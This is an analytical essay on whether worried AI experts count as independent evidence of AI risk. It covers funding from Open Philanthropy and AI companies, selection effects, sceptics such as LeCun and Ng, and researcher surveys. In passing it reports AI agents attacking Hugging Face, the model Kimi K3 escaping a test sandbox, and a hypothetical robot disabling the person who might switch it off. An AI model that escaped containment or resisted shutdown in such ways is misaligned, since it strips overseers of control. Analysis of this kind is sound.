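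This complicates Bengio's later description of himself as having looked the other way. By 2017 he had proposed several safety projects and was willing to have his students work on them. But the grant poorly explains his change of mind. Two years into it, he was still telling LeCun and Russell that dangerous machines were a long way off. He became alarmed more than a year after the grant was due to end, and within months of ChatGPT's release.

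The grant could have influenced Bengio more slowly. The foundation hoped his students would talk to its advisers and its other grantees, so it was paying for contact with people who took the risk seriously. It also said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research directions it found unpromising. That condition could discourage some kinds of research, although it did not restrict what he said in public. Open Philanthropy has also given Mila, his institute, $2 million over two years for safety research. A smaller Open Philanthropy grant supported a study of AI consciousness with Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

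Grosse's grant is harder to assess because the foundation did not publish his share of the 2022 round, which totaled $16.6 million according to Good Ventures' records. Open Philanthropy had invited researchers to apply, so it was choosing among people who already wanted to do such work. Grosse is the only visible link between the foundation and Hinton, who worked for Google until 2023.

Bengio had been warning about AI for two years when he launched LawZero in June 2025. Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reported that it had raised nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife, and he had chaired the national-security commission on AI. A Gates Foundation grant then took LawZero's total past $35 million, according to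 The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

LawZero has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. If the two governments pay all of it, the original donors will have supplied less than a tenth of LawZero's money. The donors' support came after Bengio became alarmed about AI risk, and it helped him turn a research idea into an organisation large enough to interest governments.

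### How selection can mislead without changing anyone's mind

In most of these cases, funders seem to have selected people who were already worried about AI. The recipients are sincere and were not paid to reach their views, but this selection can still mislead anyone who judges the danger by counting worried experts.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 would be worried if AI were dangerous, and 30 if it were not. A funder has enough money to give 20 worried researchers a laboratory and a public platform. It can find 20 in either case, so an outsider who sees them on television learns nothing about whether AI is dangerous. If the outsider instead picked a researcher at random and that person was worried, the odds that AI is dangerous would rise by a factor of 100/30, or about 3.3.

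Russell became prominent as a scientist through his textbook, but his centre owes much of its size to a donor who was looking for someone with Russell's views. This kind of selection is less of a concern with Hinton and Bengio. They were famous for deep learning before either was alarmed about AI, and so was LeCun, who disagrees with them, so none of the three became prominent because people concerned about AI risk chose him for his views on it.

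### The Georgetown centre

Open Philanthropy has given the Center for Security and Emerging Technology about seven times as much as it gave MIRI. The first $55 million, in January 2019, was to launch the centre and support it for five years. Open Philanthropy explains the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

The foundation complained that national-security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents. It feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make the worst risks of AI much worse, for example by starting an arms race. It took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, and had paid for outreach about the report. So at least one security insider had warned against this before the Georgetown centre existed. The foundation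 also worried that the new centre might draw attention to AI too soon and lead to harmful regulation.

Fifteen months later, Khan and Flynn argued that democracies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. Some of their colleagues then helped write export controls whose stated purpose was to keep as large a lead as possible. This was close to the opposite of what the foundation had asked for, which suggests that it was not dictating the centre's conclusions.

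The researchers may have had the freedom to disagree. The centre had five years of funding, so nobody there needed the foundation's approval in 2020 to keep their job the following year. Dewey Murdick, who became director after Matheny, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the centre had "more freedom to explore" and to find the problems that mattered most to Washington. But he was celebrating a new grant, and few directors would complain about their donor then. In the same article, a colleague said that the foundation could trust the centre to pursue the mission in its grant agreement.

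Or perhaps Open Philanthropy saw less of a conflict than there seems to be. Khan and Flynn wanted chip sales to civilian buyers in China to continue, a milder policy than the government adopted. A lead can also be useful to someone who fears accidents, if the leader uses it to slow down. The foundation gave the centre another $8 million in January 2021, after the first chip papers appeared. It had warned in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, yet it added $38.9 million in August 2021, five months after he joined the White House.

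By 2025 the foundation was paying for work on enforcing export controls. That May the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, began a study of how smugglers evade them. IST (2025) justified the project by citing the threat to American security and competitiveness and did not mention losing control of AI. The researchers the foundation funded may have persuaded it, though people usually assume that donors influence the researchers they fund.

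The foundation probably influenced the Georgetown centre mainly by affecting who got to advise the government. It described Matheny as unusually attentive to risks from new technologies and said he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. Helen Toner, the centre's director of strategy, had worked at the foundation and had been affiliated with Oxford's AI governance centre. Other founding staff came from the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and Harvard's cybersecurity project, so the team was not made up entirely of effective altruists.

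The 2019 explanation is not completely candid either, because staff at the centre reviewed it before publication. Letters about chips that the centre and the foundation exchanged before April 2020 would be better evidence. They could show that the foundation suggested the topic, which would mean it had more influence than it appears, or that it learned about the proposals when everyone else did, which would mean the researchers worked largely independently.

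### Paying for reach

The Center for AI Safety received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy in the months before it published the extinction statement in May 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists another $1.43 million in February 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave $4.03 million in April. The money paid for much of the organisation that wrote to hundreds of experts and collected their names, but it could not have caused Hinton or Bengio to worry, since both had already spoken out.

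That October, Open Philanthropy awarded the center an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about one more year of operations. It gave no public reason for leaving. Its withdrawal is harder to explain if the foundation was running a coordinated campaign, since the center was behind the supposed campaign's best-known success. The center kept operating without Open Philanthropy, so it was not wholly dependent on this donor.

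RAND is a much older institution with many other sources of income. Open Philanthropy already trusted Matheny, by then RAND's president, when it gave $5.5 million in April 2023 for him to spend as he chose. It gave another $10.5 million that October, then $2.5 million in 2024 and, also since that October, $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million in May 2025. Matheny used the money for policy training, research on new technologies and a centre for the study of China, among other things.

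These gifts matter for the agreement about chips because the same foundation has supported both MIRI and RAND, and MIRI's treaty paper relies on technical work from RAND. The two organisations did not design their similar controls independently, although the foundation may not have paid for the particular RAND report that MIRI cites.

Money from one source can also reach a recipient through several organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Georgetown centre as a principal supporter of FAR.AI, a laboratory for technical safety research, alongside Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Tallinn. The Georgetown centre's own money has come mostly from Coefficient Giving, so their support does not amount to two independent judgments that the laboratory deserves funding.

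### Accusations of donor influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) described this as covert influence by a group with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. A week later *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked most of the capital's new AI policy groups to effective altruism. Some of these groups wanted limits on developing advanced models.

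The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that places such fellows, says the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That answers the charge that it rejects people for their opinions, but the fellows could still be self-selected, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply.

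Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the complaint in July 2024. He wrote to four federal agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he said Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside" to protect themselves from competition. But Moskovitz's foundation is not an AI company, and Cruz did not identify any policy that a fellow had changed to suit a donor.

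His complaint about RAND was more specific and concerned President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which required companies to report large training runs. In a letter, the Senate Commerce Committee accused RAND of supplying substantial drafts for the order and said the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson said it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson also told reporters that RAND exists to do research and share it.

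If Cruz is right about the drafts, this case is a strong example of the foundation's reach, because its first gift to RAND came six months before the order. It is weaker evidence that the gift changed anyone's advice. RAND's experts might have recommended the same rules with other funding, and their earlier drafts and emails might show whether they would have. Cruz later asked the Justice Department to investigate Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, where several leading compute researchers had worked. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he suspected the centre of lobbying without registering as a foreign agent.

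The most detailed accusation about the chip controls is in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), which used government records to show that Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan into the White House from Georgetown under the same personnel law. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time both men joined the administration. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. The critics see a conflict of interest because an investor in Anthropic had funded the men who promoted a policy Anthropic wanted.

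Khan and Flynn published their case for chip controls in April 2020, before Moskovitz made the investment, so the investment cannot explain where the idea came from. It could still have given him a reason to favor such controls. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The records also show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers funded him while he worked on the controls. Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. This is a good answer to the charge that a donor gave him orders, but it leaves open how much he owed his opportunity to a centre that one donor almost entirely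 funded. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

### Money from AI companies

AI companies have far more money than these donors, and many of them would profit from weaker rules. *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that Google gave $3.36 million to a team of researchers at Bengio's institute in November 2016. That is more than twice the $1.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's group for safety research the following year. If the smaller grant could have made him more alarmed about AI, Google's could have made him less alarmed, and he remained fairly calm for the next six years. He explains those years by saying that he wanted to feel good about his work, a motive that would apply to any scientist whose field was suddenly attracting corporate money.

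Salaries create a stronger financial interest than grants. Hinton became frightened of AI while he was still a Google employee, which financial interest cannot easily explain, and he left before he criticised the technology freely. LeCun was working for Facebook when he argued against Russell in 2019 that designers could keep machines under control. Financial interest could help explain his confidence, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

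Companies also want different rules. Cruz suspects established AI developers of welcoming regulation that would burden smaller rivals. Nvidia loses sales to export controls, and its trade association has resisted chip tracking. LawZero lists Nvidia among its supporters, even though Bengio has co-written a study of how governments could use chips to control AI. Nvidia could have a commercial reason to help whether or not it agrees with him, since training a full-scale Scientist AI would take many chips.

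## People with the same background who disagreed

A funder can make worried experts look more numerous than they are by choosing whom to support, and a writer can do the same by choosing whom to describe. Suppose 1,000 people work in each of three fields, and 5% of each come to fear losing control of AI. A writer looking for convergence will find 50 examples in every field, enough for three persuasive stories about people reaching the same conclusion separately. Even if every story is accurate, readers will learn nothing from them about the other 2,850 people.

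This selection problem affects any account that follows only Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky, because their routes attracted attention after they had reached similar conclusions. Self-selection can also skew an audience's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard. Before the event, attendees gave an average estimate of 50.5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

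One safeguard is to pick a group by a rule unrelated to its members' views on risk and count everyone in it. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are such a group, though a very small one, and one of them disagrees with the other two.

### LeCun's case against alarm

LeCun did not sign the extinction statement of May 2023, as The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted at the time. Neither did the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had just asked the Senate for more regulation, so a missing signature alone is weak evidence of someone's views. But LeCun has explained his position many times, and the events of 2026 have not changed it. He said he had "zero concerns" about the year's rogue AI incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

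LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul in October. *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026) quotes him as saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software development, it only replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He also said it doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and he thinks AI will need an entirely new kind of system to predict what to do next as people can. He expects gradual progress in many fields, so he thinks no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and take over. He also trusts engineers to make AI safe, and said that with proper standards, developing it is safer than building a jet.

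In a 2024 interview, Nicholas Thompson suggested that Hinton worried more than LeCun because he thought the systems were much more powerful than LeCun did, and Hinton agreed that this was "a main difference". In Digital Watch's transcript, Hinton says that AI "really is intelligent already", whereas LeCun thinks a cat is more intelligent.

The strength of Hinton's argument about copying depends on this premise. LeCun can accept that thousands of identical models can pool what they learn. Pooling could make them better than any person at reasoning and planning if they learn to do both, but if they learn little more than a record of human writing, it only gives them a larger record.

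The year's advances count against LeCun on this premise. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem went beyond what people already knew. AI research also consists largely of mathematics and software, the exceptions LeCun allows, so a system that excelled only at those could speed up the development of its successors, even if LeCun is right that it would be fairly helpless in the physical world. Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

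Even if LeCun changed his mind about intelligence, he would probably not agree with Hinton, because they also disagree about control. LeCun blames the Hugging Face break-in on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". But in Russell's example, a robot asked to fetch coffee is also doing what it was asked to do when it disables the person who might switch it off.

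Better sandboxes would help settle this. If competent engineers can build ones that keep working as models improve, LeCun is right that such incidents are "totally preventable". But in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The institute specialises in testing AI, so carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

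LeCun has a financial interest in this argument. He now runs AMI Labs, and *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that he was raising $1 billion for his own approach to AI, which will be worth more if language models reach a dead end. But he was already dismissing the danger in 2019, long before he founded the company. He says that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, and points out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. That is a fair reason not to count Anthropic's leaders and Open Philanthropy as separate voices, but it can't explain why Hinton changed his mind while at Google.

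### Ng and Jordan

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep-learning team, answered the extinction statement a week after it appeared. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He listed bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power as real problems, but expected the benefits to outweigh them. He also worried that regulators who spend time on doomsday scenarios will have less time for privacy and antitrust law.

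Ng's request for a mechanism was reasonable in June 2023, when chatbots could do little on their own. His appeal to history is weaker. He cited a website of past panics, including fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. The collection has its own selection problem because it leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos. Ng promised to keep an open mind, talk to people who saw a danger and report back. He wrote his letter three years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so it may not reflect his current views.

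Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, has considered the events of 2026 and remains unconvinced. In an October interview, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that talk of it becomes very harmful once it dominates public debate (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Bengio did postdoctoral research with Jordan, so they are another case of people with shared training reaching opposite conclusions. Jordan also supervised Ng's doctorate, so the sceptics' agreement with one another should be discounted as much as Hinton's and Bengio's.

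### What surveys of researchers found

Ng cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who said that a "large, quiet majority" of the field did not share the fears of the loud safety crowd. Surveys can test this claim because they reach people who never sign letters or give interviews.

An early survey already linked the field to the rationalist route through Bostrom, who helped to choose both the questions and the groups surveyed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, a decade before Hinton spoke out. The median respondent gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by around 2040–2050. Respondents put the chance that it would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three, though a bad outcome can fall far short of extinction.

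In the largest survey, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those it had contacted. One version of its main question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers to that version was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question.

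Manning was therefore right that most researchers did not expect catastrophe. But the typical respondent gave it a one-in-twenty chance, which is hard to reconcile with Ng's view that there was no meaningful risk.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about reasons as well. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

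| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

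The first two rows add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can think that researchers should worry about catastrophe and also that most talk of it is exaggerated. Bruce Schneier gave roughly this explanation for signing the extinction statement.

Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about instrumental goals. Studying the argument may persuade people, or people may study it only if they are already worried.

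The last row of the table is more useful for judging independence. Among academics, 70% barely knew the term, yet on average academics agreed almost as strongly as the safety researchers that AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. Many of them can't have learned the idea from the technical literature, though they could have picked it up from films.

Field's sample was also subject to selection. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field, and the survey's definition of advanced AI came from a MIRI employee. If all 111 people answered the item in the first row, the 77% who agreed were about 85 people, or 8% of those Field had emailed. We don't know what the 90% who didn't respond think. Like the two earlier surveys, this one predates the events of 2026.

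### Dissent among security experts and rationalists

In Washington, support for chip controls doesn't imply support for limits at home, as Senator Banks's goal of American dominance shows. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, like LeCun, treated the Hugging Face break-in as a management failure at OpenAI. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a national-security think tank, that President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Banks, Bessent and Trump could all read the same incident reports as the scientists who called for a slowdown.

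Other analysts oppose the strategy behind the controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China's lag at the frontier at two or three months, down from an estimated 12 to 14. The lag shrank while Washington was tightening its restrictions, but that doesn't show that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed faster without them. The essay also disputes the idea that whoever leads in AI will win a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence*. It notes that in 2025 the most-used model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month. If a lead in AI does not last, some hawks and some rationalists have made the same mistake.

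Among people who accept the rationalists' framework, estimates of the danger vary widely. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research scientists say that if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". Evan Hubinger, formerly at MIRI and now at Anthropic, also believes that AI could kill everyone and that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, in a September post that Smith (2026) reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

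These forecasts are not directly comparable, because MIRI's assumes that such AI arrives and Hubinger's does not. Suppose the chance of its arriving within ten years is 60%. If catastrophe would almost certainly follow, the overall risk is close to 60%. An overall risk of 10% would mean that catastrophe follows in only one case out of six. Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum, so he may be closer to MIRI than this suggests, but he is clearly less certain.

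Some people with a similar background reject the alarm about AI risk altogether. Former researchers at Epoch, an organisation that measures AI progress, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. The founders take very capable AI as seriously as MIRI does, but they want to build it. A MIRI researcher was among those who condemned the venture.

### A fourth route from Beijing?

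On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that might seem to show a fourth route to concern about AI risk. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, a China analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later, in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the editors evidently stood by it.

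A warning that the Party reached by itself would be valuable evidence, because American donors and Californian social circles could hardly explain it. Qing Yuan quotes Xi Jinping and cites the World Bank for figures on how few countries control the AI industry, but names no source for the warning, so we have to infer where it came from.

Some of the wording had appeared earlier in China. The Straits Times traces it to a September 2024 safety framework, drawn up under China's internet regulator, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *The Dialectics of AI Development and Governance in the Metaphor of the Fine Horse* (2026) added that without reins it could become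 a wild horse beyond human control. Qing Yuan ends with the same metaphor and uses the same Chinese verb as Xinhua for breaking away from human control.

However, the 2024 list closely resembles the argument about instrumental goals, and "intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase from 1965. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Chinese scientists tend not to picture self-improvement as a rapid, software-driven explosion, which makes it more likely that Qing Yuan borrowed the idea. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some Chinese readers take the term to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

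Chinese experts also had plenty of contact with Western ones. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which the same regulator organises. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report, which warned of risks to "even human survival". That month the newsletter also covered a senior legal scholar, Zhou Hui, who cited leading AI scientists on misaligned superintelligence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main job of China's AI safety body was to represent the country in international discussions. In September, Cowhig (2026) translated a *Global Times* story that repeated Axios's report of extinction warnings from Anthropic researchers.

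The "signs" of escape could also have come from abroad. The Hugging Face attack involved American agents, and Kimi K3, although Chinese, escaped a British test. But some evidence does come from China. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) mentions a Shanghai laboratory that tested five open-weight models and found early, measurable signs that people could lose control of such systems. If Qing Yuan relied on work like that, the essay would be stronger independent evidence than if its author had read about OpenAI.

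The warning also suits the essay's political argument. Qing Yuan attacks unilateral export controls for splitting the world's AI industry and argues that no country can handle the risks alone. A danger that crosses borders is a good reason to demand cooperation and an end to the controls. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's proposal to do so as "fearmongering". Lee argues that Chinese officials worry mainly about whether AI will weaken the Party's command over information and social order. That worry would give the government a reason to keep AI under control even if it doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion.

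A year earlier, a leading state think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because, although it would be very severe, it was unlikely soon. The essay may reflect a real change of mind, but it looks more like a Chinese adaptation of the existing argument than a separate discovery. Early drafts of the 2024 framework and their references could show otherwise.

### Disagreement and conversion

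In the worked example at the start, hearing an expert affirm the danger multiplied an outsider's odds by four, and hearing one deny it divided them by four. If Hinton and Bengio affirm it, LeCun denies it and all three judge independently, an outsider who began at 10% ends at about 31%, the same as after hearing only one expert affirm it. If Bengio's agreement only doubles the odds because it partly depends on Hinton's, the outsider ends at about 18%. On these numbers, one well-informed dissenter reverses most of the increase from the other two.

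A defender of the argument can reply that these three opinions should not count equally. LeCun has dismissed the danger for years, so his dismissal in 2026 was as predictable as Yudkowsky affirming the danger. It was much less predictable that Hinton and Bengio would turn against work that had made them famous.

Suppose a scientist in their position has a 10% chance of raising the alarm if AI is dangerous and a 1% chance if it is not. Raising the alarm then multiplies the odds that AI is dangerous by ten. Not raising it multiplies them by 90/99, or about 0.91, so LeCun's refusal to change his mind would barely reduce them.

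The reply depends on conversion requiring a sacrifice, and Jordan doubts that it does. He says that young researchers who resign in protest know they will attract attention, and that they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, his post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" drew 170 million views. Hinton was 75 and had meant to retire anyway, and Bengio kept his professorship. If fame or a clear conscience would lead 5% of such scientists to raise the alarm even if AI were harmless, each conversion only doubles the odds that AI is dangerous.

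Selection matters here too. Anthropic and OpenAI have about 16,000 employees between them, going by LinkedIn. If even 1% of them would resign in alarm over harmless technology, that would be 160 resignations, and one is enough for a news story. The fact that somebody resigned is therefore not informative, though Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe may be. Hinton and Bengio are better evidence, since both were famous before they became alarmed.

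People who stop worrying about AI risk rarely announce it, so these changes of mind are harder to find. AI Impacts could look for changes in both directions by asking the same 2,778 researchers its 2023 question again and counting how many raised their estimates and how many lowered them.
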